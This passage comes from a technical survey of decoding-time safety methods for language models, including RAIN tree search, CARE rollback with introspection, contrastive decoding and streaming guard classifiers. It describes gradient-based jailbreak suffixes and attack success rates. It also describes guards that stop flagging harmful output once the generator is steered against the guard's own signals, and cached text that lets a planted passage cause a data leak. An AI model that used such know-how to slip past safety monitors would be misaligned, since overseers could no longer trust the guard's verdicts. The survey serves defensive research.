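With that bonus, the search provably converges on the best choice as visits accumulate. AlphaZero's developers added the probability $p$ and changed the bonus to $\sqrt{N}/(1+n)$, which falls faster as a chunk collects visits of its own. They apparently found this form by experiment, and the theoretical justification came later. Weichart derives alternatives that also account for how much an option's results vary, and these matched or beat PUCT on a range of benchmarks without extra computation. RAIN's rule is therefore a sensible and well-tested default, but there is no reason to think it is the best one for text.

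### A worked search

Suppose that, for the earlier question about the neighbour's barking dog, a base model proposes three opening chunks: A, "Poison it", with probability 0.6; B, "You could", with probability 0.3; and C, "Talk to", with probability 0.1. This example uses $c=2$ and omits the adjustment for similar chunks. The table gives the selection scores at the start of each pass and the self-evaluation score the pass returns.

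| Pass | A | B | C | Chunk visited | Score returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A | −1 |
| 2 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B | 0 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 0.42 | 0.28 | B | −1 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −0.15 | 0.35 | C | +1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 1.20 | C | +1 |
| 6 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 1.15 | C | +1 |

At the start, no chunk has been visited, so every bonus is zero and all three chunks tie. RAIN takes the most probable chunk, A, and the model judges it harmful. On the second pass, $N=1$. A's selection score is $-1+2\times0.6\times\sqrt{1}/2=-0.40$ and B's is $0+2\times0.3\times\sqrt{1}/1=0.60$, so the search tries B.

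B scores 0, which happens when the model gives opposite verdicts under the two orderings of the options. Its text, "You could", gives the model little to judge. The third pass goes through B to one of its continuations, perhaps "You could put something in its food", and the longer text scores −1. B's average drops to −0.5. C now has the highest selection score, but only because its bonus grew from 0.20 to 0.35 while the search visited its siblings.

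C scores +1, and the search stays with it. Each visit also extends the text. The fourth pass scores "Talk to", the fifth might score "Talk to the owner", and the sixth a text one chunk longer. The search therefore extends high-scoring branches furthest. This partly solves the problem of judging fragments, because C's value is now the average score of three texts of increasing length. However, the bare fragment's score still has a third of the weight in that average, and its share shrinks only with more visits.

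After six passes, A has one visit, B two and C three, and RAIN commits "Talk to", a chunk the model originally gave a 10% chance. If the search had continued and C had always scored +1, it would have stayed on C until the thirteenth pass, then returned to "Poison it" because A's bonus had grown large enough. Revisiting an opening is the only way to find out that its first score was a mistake, though it seems wasteful in this case.

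### When the search stops and what it commits

A search makes at least $T_m$ passes and at most $T$. Once it has made $T_m$ passes, it stops as soon as the most-visited chunk below the root has a value at or above the threshold $V$. Easy questions therefore finish quickly, since the first chunk the model proposes usually scores well and remains the most visited.

With $T_m=4$ and $V=0.8$, the example would run for all six passes. After the fourth, the most-visited chunk is B, with a value of −0.5. C has a value of 1 but only one visit. B and C tie at two visits each after the fifth pass, and after the sixth, C leads with a value of 1, which ends the search.

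If $T$ allowed only four passes, RAIN would instead commit "You could", the chunk with the most visits, even though the search had scored its only continuation as harmful and had already found something better. The threshold $V$ can end a search early, but it does not keep a low-valued chunk out of the answer when the passes run out. Li and colleagues describe the search as continuing until the model judges its output harmless, which is accurate only for searches that succeed within $T$ passes. The damage in this case would probably be small, because the next search could still complete the sentence as "You could talk to the owner", but a worse chunk would be harder to correct.

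The paper also describes the outer loop's choice in two different ways. In the text, Li and colleagues divide each chunk's visit count by the total and use the results as the probabilities of the next chunk. In the pseudocode, the system appends the most-visited chunk. In the example, the pseudocode always picks C, while sampling would pick C half the time, B a third of the time and A, "Poison it", a sixth of the time. A and B both have negative values, so sampling would append a chunk with a negative value in half of all runs, even though the search had correctly identified C as the good one.

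AlphaZero covers both versions with one formula. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of choosing an option as proportional to $n^{1/\tau}$, where $n$ is the option's visit count and $\tau$ is a temperature. At $\tau=1$, this is sampling in proportion to visits. At $\tau=0.5$, C's chance in the example rises to 64%, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, the choice is always the most-visited option. Always choosing the most-visited option, as the pseudocode does, seems better for a safety method, because random choice adds a kind of variety to the answers that there is little reason to want.

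### Sharing scores between similar chunks

Each pass costs several calls to the model, so Li and colleagues try to learn more from each score. If "To rob" leads to a harmful text, then "For robbing" probably does too, and the search should not need a separate visit to discover it. When a chunk on the path receives a score, the system compares its embedding with those of its siblings. If the similarity $s_{xy}$ between a sibling $X$ and the scored chunk $Y$ exceeds a threshold, the sibling receives a fraction of a visit:

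$$v_X\leftarrow\frac{v_X\,n_X+\gamma\,s_{xy}\,s(Y)}{n_X+\gamma\,s_{xy}},\qquad n_X\leftarrow n_X+\gamma\,s_{xy}$$

Here $v_X$ and $n_X$ are the sibling's value and visit count, $s(Y)$ is the score from the pass, and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1, set to 0.2 in the experiments. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Visit counts can therefore be fractions.

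Take a sibling with no earlier visits, a similarity of 0.5, $\gamma=0.2$ and a score of −1. The weight is $0.2\times0.5=0.1$, so the visit count becomes 0.1. The value becomes

$$\frac{0\times0+0.1\times(-1)}{0+0.1}=-1$$

An untried chunk thus takes on the full −1 even if its similarity is only moderate, because the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. In Li and colleagues' illustration, with a similarity of 0.5 and $\gamma=1$, the value of "For robbing" falls from 0 to −0.5, but their formula gives −1. Their visit count of 0.5 agrees with the formula.

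The discrepancy matters because the discount is meant to limit the harm from inaccurate embeddings. It does this for a sibling that the search has already visited, since a chunk with one visit and a score of +1 would drop only to $(1-0.1)/1.1=0.82$. For an untried sibling, the discount affects only how easily later visits can correct the borrowed value. A first visit scoring +1 would raise the value from −1 to the same 0.82, but the search has to visit the chunk first.

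In the dog example, suppose the embeddings of "Poison it" and "Talk to" had a similarity of 0.5, perhaps because both are short commands, and this was high enough to pass the threshold. After the first pass, C would have a value of −1 and a selection score of −0.81 instead of 0.20. On the fourth pass, the search would return to A, with a score of 0.06, rather than try C, with a score of −0.68. The threshold is therefore the more important safeguard, and a low setting could make a short search miss the one good opening.

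RAIN also uses embeddings to decide when to sample more candidates. If all the candidates at some point have low values and their embeddings vary very little, they are all poor and similar in meaning, so more visits would add little information. The system then samples an additional chunk, a step Li and colleagues call dynamic node addition. In their example, the first two candidates for answering "How to rob?" are "To rob" and "For robbing". Once both have low values, the model supplies a third, "Robbing is", which leads to "illegal", and RAIN commits to it. Without this step, the search could only choose between two ways of beginning the same bad answer. The new chunk still comes from the frozen model, so the step helps only if the model is likely enough to produce a better opening in a few more samples.

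The embeddings come from Sentence-BERT, a separate neural network that other researchers trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Li and colleagues list needing no additional models as an advantage of RAIN over RLHF, and they conclude that a model's capacity for alignment is "entirely self-contained". Neither claim is strictly true of the full method, because Sentence-BERT takes up memory and adds its own information about which phrases are similar. Sentence-BERT does not judge harm, though, and it is tiny compared with a language model with 30 billion parameters, so the practical claim about memory is nearly right. To rely on the language model alone, RAIN would have to drop both features that use the embeddings or take the embeddings from the language model's own activations.

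### How much each part contributes

Li and colleagues removed RAIN's components one after another and tested each version on LLaMA-2-chat 13B, a tuned model, under an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The attack uses the model's gradients to find a string of odd-looking tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to comply. The removals are cumulative, so each row also lacks everything removed in the rows above it.

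| Version of RAIN | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 19% |
| Without the similarity update | 22% |
| Also without dynamic node addition | 25% |
| Also without the exploration bonus ($c=0$) | 27% |

Each removal raised the attack's success rate by only two or three points. The first two components use Sentence-BERT, so the version that relies on the language model alone let through 25% of attacks instead of 19%. The version in the last row is still a tree search with self-evaluation, guided only by average scores.

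These differences are small enough to warrant caution. If the test had used 100 requests, each rate would have a standard error of about four percentage points, larger than any single step in the table. The consistent direction of the differences is somewhat reassuring. Because the components were removed cumulatively, the comparison does not show what each contributes by itself. The exploration bonus might matter more with the similarity update in place, because it eventually sends the search back to a chunk that the update has wrongly given a bad score. The comparison also omits ordinary decoding on the same model, so it cannot show how much of RAIN's protection comes from the search as a whole. The results do suggest that the refinements matter less than the basic cycle of scoring and going back.

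### What the visit counts approximate

The search commits the most-visited chunk rather than the one with the highest average score. The usual reason is that a visit count is less affected by a single lucky score. One such score can give a chunk an average of +1, but the chunk collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well.

Grill and colleagues (2020) give a deeper reason in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, which connects the rule to the objective that tuning and decoding share. They studied AlphaZero's selection formula, which is the same as RAIN's, and showed that the shares of visits approximate the solution of

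$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_a \pi(a)\,v(a)-\lambda_N D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi),\qquad \lambda_N=\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{K+N}$$

where $a$ runs over the $K$ options, $\pi(a)$ is the probability to be chosen for each, and $p$ is the distribution that the network started with. This resembles the RLHF objective, with two differences. The divergence runs in the opposite direction, from the original distribution to the new one, and the price $\lambda_N$ falls as the search goes on. With three options and $c=2$, it is 0.54 after six visits and 0.19 after 100. A longer search thus has an effect similar to lowering $\beta$: the original model's preferences count for less and the scores for more.

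This optimum can be calculated directly. For the dog example it gives the following.

| | A: "Poison it" | B: "You could" | C: "Talk to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of visits after pass 4 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Optimum after pass 4 | 16% | 11% | 73% |
| Share of visits after pass 6 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Optimum after pass 6 | 16% | 10% | 74% |

The RLHF form of the penalty, with the same weight of 0.54, would give shares of 11%, 14% and 74%, so the direction of the divergence makes little difference here. The lag in the visit counts makes a large difference, because a single good score for C raises its optimal share to 73% at once, while its share of visits takes several more passes to catch up.

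Grill and colleagues identify this lag as a weakness of AlphaZero when it runs few simulations relative to the number of options. They instead compute the optimum from the values and act on that. The modified program reliably outperformed the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially with small search budgets. RAIN probably works with small budgets too, since it takes only about four times as long as ordinary decoding. Replacing its visit counts with the computed optimum would need no further calls to the language model, so it is an obvious change to try. However, the search would then rely more on individual scores, which is a drawback when the scorer is a 7-billion-parameter model whose scores are close to random.

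The analysis assumes that the original probabilities of the options add up to 1. RAIN's do not, at least as Li and colleagues define them, because each is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a chunk. For ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the product is about 0.001. Such small numbers make the exploration bonus almost vanish. If the three chunks in the example had probabilities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, the first six passes would be the same as before, because the scores alone happen to determine them. But the second visit to A, which came on the thirteenth pass, would come only after more than 100,000 passes. A suitable value of $c$ therefore depends on the length of a chunk. Ugadiarov and colleagues avoid the problem in their own search by rescaling the probabilities of the sampled candidates to add up to 1.

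Their results also suggest that more search is not always better. They used the AlphaZero method, including PUCT, to guide a fine-tuned Llama2-7B through grade-school mathematics problems, with a trained value network as the scorer. With a medium budget of 6,000–8,000 tokens per problem, the model solved 56.7%. With 16,000–18,000 tokens, it solved 53.6%, about the same as best-of-32 with 3,500 tokens. On the problems it got wrong, the search had concentrated on a few options and barely tried the rest, and the imbalance grew with the budget. Because the method chose the most-visited option at the end, it kept the early favourite.

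Ugadiarov and colleagues replaced PUCT at the root with sequential halving, which forces the search to spread its visits. With eight candidates and 24 passes, the search visits each candidate once and drops the worse half. It then visits the remaining four twice each, and the last two four times each. They also added random noise to the initial ranking so that the set of candidates varies. With these changes, accuracy rose with the budget, reaching 58.4% at the largest. In a separate test, where the method scored 60.1%, going back to PUCT at the root lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

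The selection rule and the preference for the most-visited option carry over to harmlessness, but the figures do not, because the tasks were mathematical and the value network had been trained for them. RAIN may avoid the problem by stopping early, and dynamic node addition gives it some protection when all the options it favours are bad. Neither would help if a mediocre chunk kept scoring just above the threshold while an excellent one stayed untried.

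### Tree of Thoughts and other relatives

Four months before RAIN, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had proposed letting a language model search over its own reasoning steps and judge the branches. Its best-known test is the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 proposes possible first equations, then rates whether the numbers left after each can make 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The system keeps the five most promising partial solutions, extends each by another equation, and repeats.

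GPT-4 solved 74% of the games this way, compared with 4% when it wrote out its reasoning in a single run. It solved 45% when it kept only one state at each step, so rating the steps and keeping alternatives both helped. About 60% of the single runs had already failed after the first equation, or roughly the first three words (such as "4 + 9"). RAIN addresses the same problem of early mistakes.

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) breaks the method into a way of proposing the next step, a way of evaluating partial solutions and a search strategy. RAIN has all three, and its chunks would count as "thoughts" under that paper's definition, which allows a thought to end at a fixed length. Li and colleagues nevertheless call their lookahead and backtracking dissimilar from Yao's, and the search strategy does differ considerably. In the Game of 24, Yao's system moves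 forward one step at a time, keeps the five best partial solutions and never returns to the rest. For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a depth-first search, which follows the most promising branch until the model rates it as hopeless, then returns to the previous step and tries the next candidate. This is closer to rewinding, but the search never revisits a branch after a poor rating. RAIN can return to any branch, more or less often depending on its average rating, so it tolerates a single wrong rating better. Yao and colleagues left Monte Carlo tree search to future work.

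The methods also search over different units. Yao and colleagues advise making a thought small enough that the model can produce varied candidates and large enough that it can judge them. They choose the unit to suit the task, so a thought may be an equation, a word in a crossword, or a plan for a story. A RAIN chunk has a set number of tokens and can end in the middle of a phrase, where there may be little to judge.

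Finally, anyone can check whether a puzzle's solution equals 24, so the evaluation of partial solutions only has to guide the search towards answers that a separate test can confirm. RAIN has no such test for harmlessness and uses the same self-evaluation to guide the search, determine when it can stop and approve the result.

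## Rolling back only when a safety check fails

RAIN runs its search for every chunk of every answer, even when the answer would have been harmless anyway. It takes less computation to let the model write normally and go back only when a safety check fails. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes and tests such a system. If no check fails, the answer is exactly what ordinary decoding would have produced. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) pursues the same aim with a method that doesn't use rollback, leaves many answers unchanged, and keeps the rate of mistaken interventions close to a level chosen in advance.

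### Holding back the newest text

Chat systems usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, which makes it awkward to delete text the user has already seen. CARE therefore keeps the newest $b$ tokens in a hidden buffer and shows older ones to the user as new ones arrive. After every $b/2$ new tokens, a guard model checks the question and the whole answer so far, including the hidden tokens, and labels the answer safe or unsafe.

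The main experiment sets $b=40$, so when the model has written 200 tokens, the user has seen 160. If the guard labels the text unsafe at that point, the system deletes tokens 161 to 200 and the model writes 40 new ones, usually with some change to how it writes them. The guard checks again, and the process repeats until the text passes or the system has made $N$ attempts, five in this experiment. If every attempt fails, generation continues anyway, so CARE does not guarantee a safe answer. Hu and colleagues suggest a fixed refusal as a better last resort but did not test one.

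The system must also roll back the KV cache by $b$ steps, because the model predicts the next token from these stored results instead of reprocessing the earlier text. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) tests what happens in seven families of open models when text is deleted but its cache is kept. Whenever a planted passage would have made an agent leak data, the cache left over from the deleted passage caused the same leak.

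### Why the second attempt has to differ

The simplest response to a failed check is to delete the buffer and sample again with the same settings. Hu and colleagues' method, which they call introspection, adds a step. In a separate prompt, the system shows the model the question and its rejected answer, asks for a brief self-criticism, and tells it to begin with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The system puts up to $b$ tokens of the self-criticism into the empty buffer, and the model continues from there. The rejected buffer text is no longer in the context at that point, which should avoid much of the negative effect that Cheng and colleagues found from failed attempts.

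Hu and colleagues tested this on BeaverTails, a dataset for measuring the safety and quality of answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, wrote the answers with a system prompt to avoid harmful content. To measure quality, GPT-4o compared each answer with one of its own, and a score of 50 means parity. Waiting tokens are the $b$ tokens a user waits for at the start, plus another $b$ for each retry.

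| Response to a failed check | Harmful answers | Quality | Waiting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 12.28% | – | – |
| Delete and resample | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Insert only the fixed opening phrase | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Self-criticism without the fixed phrase | 5.79% | 54.72 | 58.26 |
| Introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Rewinding alone removed only 18% of the harmful answers, while rewinding with introspection removed 63%. If each of the five retries had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 4% for rewinding alone. More likely, retries succeed easily on a few questions and almost never on many others. A new attempt tends to resemble the last one because the model samples from at most its 20 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.7, and because it starts from the same visible text that led to the rejected passage.

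Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, found the same thing more directly. They studied models that reason in writing about images and text, under attacks designed to elicit harmful answers. When a reasoning step scored below a safety threshold, they drew up to 20 replacements and kept the safest, but even the best of 20 stayed below the threshold. When they added the words "Wait, think safely" before sampling, two samples could be enough to reach it.

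Their explanation is that safe continuations exist but are very unlikely when the model is under attack. If one step in a thousand were safe, 20 samples would include one only about 2% of the time. The added phrase, like any prompt, changes these probabilities. The method, SafeThink, reduced the average success rate of attacks from 44.01% to 5.30%, while accuracy on a visual mathematics test barely changed (63.51% to 63.46%). Steering within the first three reasoning steps was usually enough. Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using 500 examples from the same four benchmarks, so it may work less well on unfamiliar attacks.

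Wording matters more in SafeThink than in CARE. In SafeThink, phrases that mentioned safety worked, but "Wait, think again" did not. In CARE, replacing the apology with "...wait..." left the rate of harmful answers practically unchanged at 4.44%, presumably because the prompt still included an instruction to self-criticize. Some extra randomness in the self-criticism also helped, and a temperature of 1.1 gave the best results.

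The lower quality score with introspection, 55.95 against 58.34 without it, is harder to interpret. GPT-4o was told to score answers on helpfulness, relevance and concision, but its instructions did not mention safety. Harmful answers may therefore have earned points for being helpful, in which case part of the drop comes from the method preventing such answers, as intended.

### Contrastive decoding, always on or only after a rollback

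Rollback also makes it possible to use interventions that are too damaging to apply all the time. Contrastive decoding runs a second, deliberately bad model beside the main one and penalises the tokens that the bad model favours. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

$$\ell'(y_t)=\ell_{\text{main}}(y_t)-\alpha\,\ell_{\text{bad}}(y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is a candidate for the next token and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For the bad model, Hu and colleagues used a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its safety training undone, and instructed it in the system prompt to ignore moral and legal limits.

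With this correction on every token of every answer, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 reduced harmful answers from 12.28% to 6.55%, but quality fell almost to zero, probably because the correction removes most of what the two models share, including their grammar. At $\alpha=1$, each token's new probability is proportional to the main model's probability divided by the bad model's. If both models give "the" a probability of 0.5, its ratio is 1. A word that makes no sense in the sentence might have a probability of 0.001 in the main model and 0.0001 in the bad one. Its ratio is then 10, which makes it ten times as likely as "the" to be chosen.

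Applying the same correction at the same strength, but only to refill the buffer after a rollback, left 4.57% of answers harmful, with a quality of 49.63. Most answers never trigger the correction, and the rest receive it for a few dozen tokens at a time. The guard also rejects bad refills, which the always-on version cannot do.

Hu and colleagues also tried a simpler variant that rolls back once. After the first failed check, the system keeps contrastive decoding on until the answer ends and makes no further checks.

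| Strength $\alpha$ | Full CARE: harmful | Full CARE: quality | One rollback: harmful | One rollback: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.06% | 58.34 | 10.72% | 57.44 |
| 0.25 | 9.76% | 56.93 | 10.72% | 57.31 |
| 0.50 | 9.17% | 57.70 | 9.53% | 57.78 |
| 0.75 | 7.32% | 54.53 | 9.57% | 51.02 |
| 1.00 | 4.57% | 49.63 | 3.54% | 45.41 |

The first row is plain resampling, since $\alpha=0$ changes nothing. A single rollback reduced the harmful share from 12.28% to 10.72%, and up to four more retries, with checks throughout the answer, lowered it by only another 0.66 points. This is further evidence that resampling alone helps little.

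At full strength, the one-rollback variant was safer than the full system but gave worse answers, because the correction stayed on after the danger had passed. Users waited for about 40 tokens instead of 58, since the variant makes no checks after the rollback and doesn't need to hold text back again. It looks like a reasonable choice for a service that can't make repeated guard calls, although introspection gives much better answers with about one more harmful answer per hundred.

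### The guard that marks its own work

According to their appendices, Hu and colleagues used the same classifier, HarmBench-Llama-2-13b-cls, as the guard and to measure the harmful response rate. Harm that this classifier cannot recognise therefore triggers no rollback and is not counted in the results. The 4.53% is the share of final answers that the guard still classified as harmful, so the true share could be higher.

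Plain resampling and introspection used the same guard, so the problem affects the gap between their rates (10.06% and 4.53%) less than the gap between either rate and 12.28%. Even so, the gap between the two methods might be too large if an apology in the middle of an answer makes the classifier more lenient towards the rest. A third method, ARGS, also added the classifier's safety score to the logits of the ten most likely tokens. When used only after a rollback, ARGS gave 6.59% harmful answers and a quality of 56.20, compared with 11.59% and 53.12 when it was always on.

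A guard can stop flagging output that is still harmful. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) reports 359 attempts to repair a harmful passage by steering the video model away from a direction in its activations that the guard also read. The guard stopped flagging the video in 88.3% of cases, but the average number of harmful frames shown fell only from 46.25 to 40.74. CARE's introspection does not steer by the guard's internal signals, so this risk is smaller, but measuring it requires a separate judge.

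The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports that test. It used the report's own streaming guard in CARE, with the same 40-token buffer and five retries, and applied the system to Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or write out its thinking first. Two other models judged the results.

| Mode | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Quality | Waiting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, without CARE | 47.5% | 64.7% | 50.0 | – |
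| Direct, with CARE | 85.7% | 95.7% | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Thinking, without CARE | 43.8% | 59.0% | 58.1 | – |
| Thinking, with CARE | 72.0% | 88.9% | 67.8 | 101.0 |

The improvement is large under both judges, so a guard grading itself cannot fully explain it. WildGuard is the more independent judge, because a model closely related to the Qwen judge was used to label the guard's training data. After CARE, one judge still classifies about 14% of direct answers as unsafe, and the other about 4%. Thinking mode improved less and made users wait longer, perhaps because a long chain of reasoning has more places where something can go wrong.

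### Longer buffers or more retries

A longer buffer and more retries both add delay. Hu and colleagues compared the two using introspection. With one retry, the share of harmful outputs kept falling as the buffer grew from 20 to 60 tokens, reaching about 1% at 120 waiting tokens. With a fixed buffer and up to 28 retries, it levelled off near 4.5%. Quality declined gradually in both cases.

A longer buffer helps because each rollback deletes more of the passage that led to the harm, and the self-criticism has room to finish. More retries leave the visible text unchanged, so the model restarts from the same bad point each time. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to retries, however, because Hu and colleagues give the fixed buffer as 40 tokens in one place and 20 in another, and 20 tokens would barely hold the apology.

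The 1% result also needs careful interpretation. Under the definition of waiting tokens, a 60-token buffer and an average wait of 120 tokens imply an average of one rollback per answer. In the main experiment with introspection, the average was about 0.43. Either the longer buffer caused many more rollbacks, or rollbacks were counted differently in the two experiments. If nearly every answer contains a rollback, the system has lost much of the advantage of intervening only when needed.

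The count of waiting tokens also leaves out the time the guard takes. *SentGuard* reports a mean of 36 milliseconds per check and an average answer of 160 tokens in 16 chunks. If the model stops writing during every check, the delays add up to 0.58 seconds. If the guard checks each chunk while the model writes the next, and the model takes more than 36 milliseconds to write ten tokens, only the final check adds delay. *Predict, Don't React* explains that with a slower guard, a buffered answer starts late and then appears at roughly the guard's pace.

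### What the buffer cannot undo

CARE cannot remove text from the user's screen once it has left the buffer. The guard checks the text every $b/2$ tokens, so in the worst case nearly $b/2$ tokens pass between the point where it could detect harm and the next check. To catch all harmful text before it leaves the buffer, the guard must be able to detect harm within about $b/2$ tokens of its start, or 20 tokens in the main experiment.

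The classifier in Hu and colleagues' experiments is not suited to this. Its instructions include the line "Vague or very short instances do not count", which is sensible for grading finished answers but makes the classifier slow to react to the first harmful sentence. Streaming guards react faster. In almost 86% of cases with ordinary answers, the Qwen3Guard streaming model raised its first alarm within the sentence that people had marked as the first unsafe one. On answers that included written thinking, it caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens only about 67% of the time. A 40-token buffer would be too short for many of these answers, although this matters less if the service hides the thinking from users.

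Some guards instead raise the alarm too early. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares alarms with human markings on 300 responses and finds that two streaming guards, including an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, tend to react before any unsafe content appears. An early alarm does less damage in a rollback system than in one that ends the conversation, and may even help, since the text leading up to the harm is still in the buffer. But introspection would then insert an apology into a harmless answer. *FreoStream* reduces such errors by having a second model reason about where the text is heading and blocking the answer only if both models judge it unsafe. A rollback system could require the same agreement before it rewinds.

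Hu and colleagues describe the correction as invisible to the user. This is true of plain resampling, apart from the pause, but introspection leaves an apology in the answer. In one of their examples, someone asks how to make a walkway slippery. The answer begins to offer methods, breaks off to apologize for its "previous response", and then explains how to make walkways less slippery. The user sees this apology but little or none of the text it refers to. In another example, about finding out where a girl lives, the final answer contains three apologies because the guard raised two more alarms after the first correction.

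### Choosing how far to go back

A fixed buffer deletes the same number of tokens each time, so a rollback may end mid-sentence or not go back far enough to remove the mistake. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) instead deletes one claim at a time. It treats a claim as finished when the model gives a full stop or line break enough probability and the passage has reached a minimum length. If the guard rates the text as too risky, the system deletes the last claim and its part of the cache, and the model generates a replacement. The guard keeps its own cache for claims it has already approved, so it doesn't have to process them again.

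When the model gets stuck, the system changes its cache, for instance by adding random noise, so that the next attempt differs. With caching, the method took under five seconds per answer, compared with over 40 for best-of-10, and its answers had a lower average risk score. But the guard itself calculated that score, so the caution about CARE's figures applies here too.

Without the added noise, Kang and colleagues' procedure does not generally yield the same distribution as generating whole answers and discarding the unsafe ones, although they state that it does. Suppose a model begins half its answers with opening A and half with opening B, and the guard accepts both openings. Only 10% of the continuations from A are safe, while all those from B are. Discarding whole answers would leave 9% of the accepted answers (0.05/0.55) beginning with A. Replacing only the latest claim would leave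 50% beginning with A, because the system never reconsiders the opening. With a limit of five retries, all five would fail 59% of the time after A. Short rollbacks save computation but keep the earlier text even when few of its continuations are safe.

*RBCBF*, a method presented at ICML 2026, addresses this by choosing the rollback point from the risk accumulated along the text, so it can return to a decisive mistake made well before the safety check failed. It then changes the next-token probabilities according to a set of rules. In tests with adversarial prompts, it produced fewer harmful answers than earlier rollback methods, and violations recurred much less often.

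Programs are easier to repair this way because error messages often give the error's location. The system in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) checks code after each statement and goes back to the reported error. If two repairs in a row fail there, it returns to the statement containing the token where the model's uncertainty was highest. Because the model runs at temperature 0, an unchanged retry would reproduce the same code, so the system lowers the weight of continuations that have already failed.

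*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, also from ICML 2026, extends the idea to mistakes in mathematical reasoning. It monitors the model's internal activations for an abrupt change of direction, instead of using a guard to read the text. When it detects one, it rolls back the cache and adds a steering vector before the model continues. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 44.0% of the problems in the MATH-500 test this way, compared with 28.8% under ordinary decoding. Prompting the model to correct itself lowered the score to 19.8%. Self-criticism worked well in CARE, but there an outside guard had already found the problem and the system had deleted the offending text.

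Some safeguards for reasoning models do not delete and retry. *SFCoT* (2026) scores each step and stops the reasoning if one is clearly unsafe. *ReasoningGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) inserts safety reminders during reasoning. Stopping prevents the model from trying a different continuation that might have saved the answer, while adding a reminder without deleting leaves the unsafe step in the context.

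## What rewinding can repair when the scores are wrong

Rewinding systems rely on scores for unfinished text, and some of those scores are wrong. Rewinding lets the model try again, but the same scorer usually determines both when to rewind and what to keep. Theoretical work from 2025 shows that a suitable search can recover from sizeable errors in these scores if the finished answer is scored correctly. Search doesn't correct errors in that final score, and more searching can increase their effect.

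### What a perfect scorer would allow

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, measure effort by the number of calls to the language model. In their simplest example, the model picks 0 or 1 at random at each of $D$ positions, and the only acceptable answer is all zeros. A system that can check only finished strings has to write $2^D$ of them on average, using $D$ calls for each. A system with a perfect yes-or-no scorer for partial strings can discard every 1 as it appears, so it needs about two calls per position. For 20 positions, it needs about 40 calls instead of about 21 million. They also construct a task on which every method without such a scorer needs exponentially many calls.

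Their scorer checks only whether a partial text can still become an acceptable answer. That is enough to find an acceptable answer, but not to produce such answers in the right proportions. As with C-SafeGen, two openings can both pass even though far fewer continuations of one would succeed.

A value function takes that difference into account. For an answer of $H$ steps, each a token or a chunk, Rohatgi and colleagues define the true value of the first $t$ steps as

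$$W(x,y_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1:H}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{1:t})}\big[\exp\!\big(r(x,y_{1:H})/\beta\big)\big]$$

This is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the ways the frozen model might finish the text. With it, the KL-regularised target from the first section breaks up into single steps:

$$\pi^{*}(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\;\frac{W(x,y_{1:t})}{W(x,y_{1:t-1})}$$

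When the steps are multiplied together, each intermediate value appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. The product is the model's probability for the whole answer times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by $Z(x)$, the value of the bare prompt. In the barking dog example, choosing the opening and then the ending by this rule gives the good answer 53% of the time and the poison answer 18%. These match the target exactly, so rewinding is unnecessary when the values are perfect.

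### How a 10% error grows

Nobody has perfect values for real text, because computing them would mean averaging over every possible continuation. Developers instead train a network to estimate them from sampled continuations. Rohatgi and colleagues use an example with three letters to show what can go wrong when a system relies on these estimates and never rewinds.

Suppose the model writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at each step, and an answer is acceptable if it contains no *c*, so the target is an even mix of *a* and *b*. Suppose also that the estimates are exact, except that they are 10% too high for any text ending in *a*. The system then picks *a* with probability $1.1/2.1$, or 52.4%, at each step instead of 50%.

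The table shows the consequences for answers of different lengths. Its last column is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same set of answers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Length | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, guided | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
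| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

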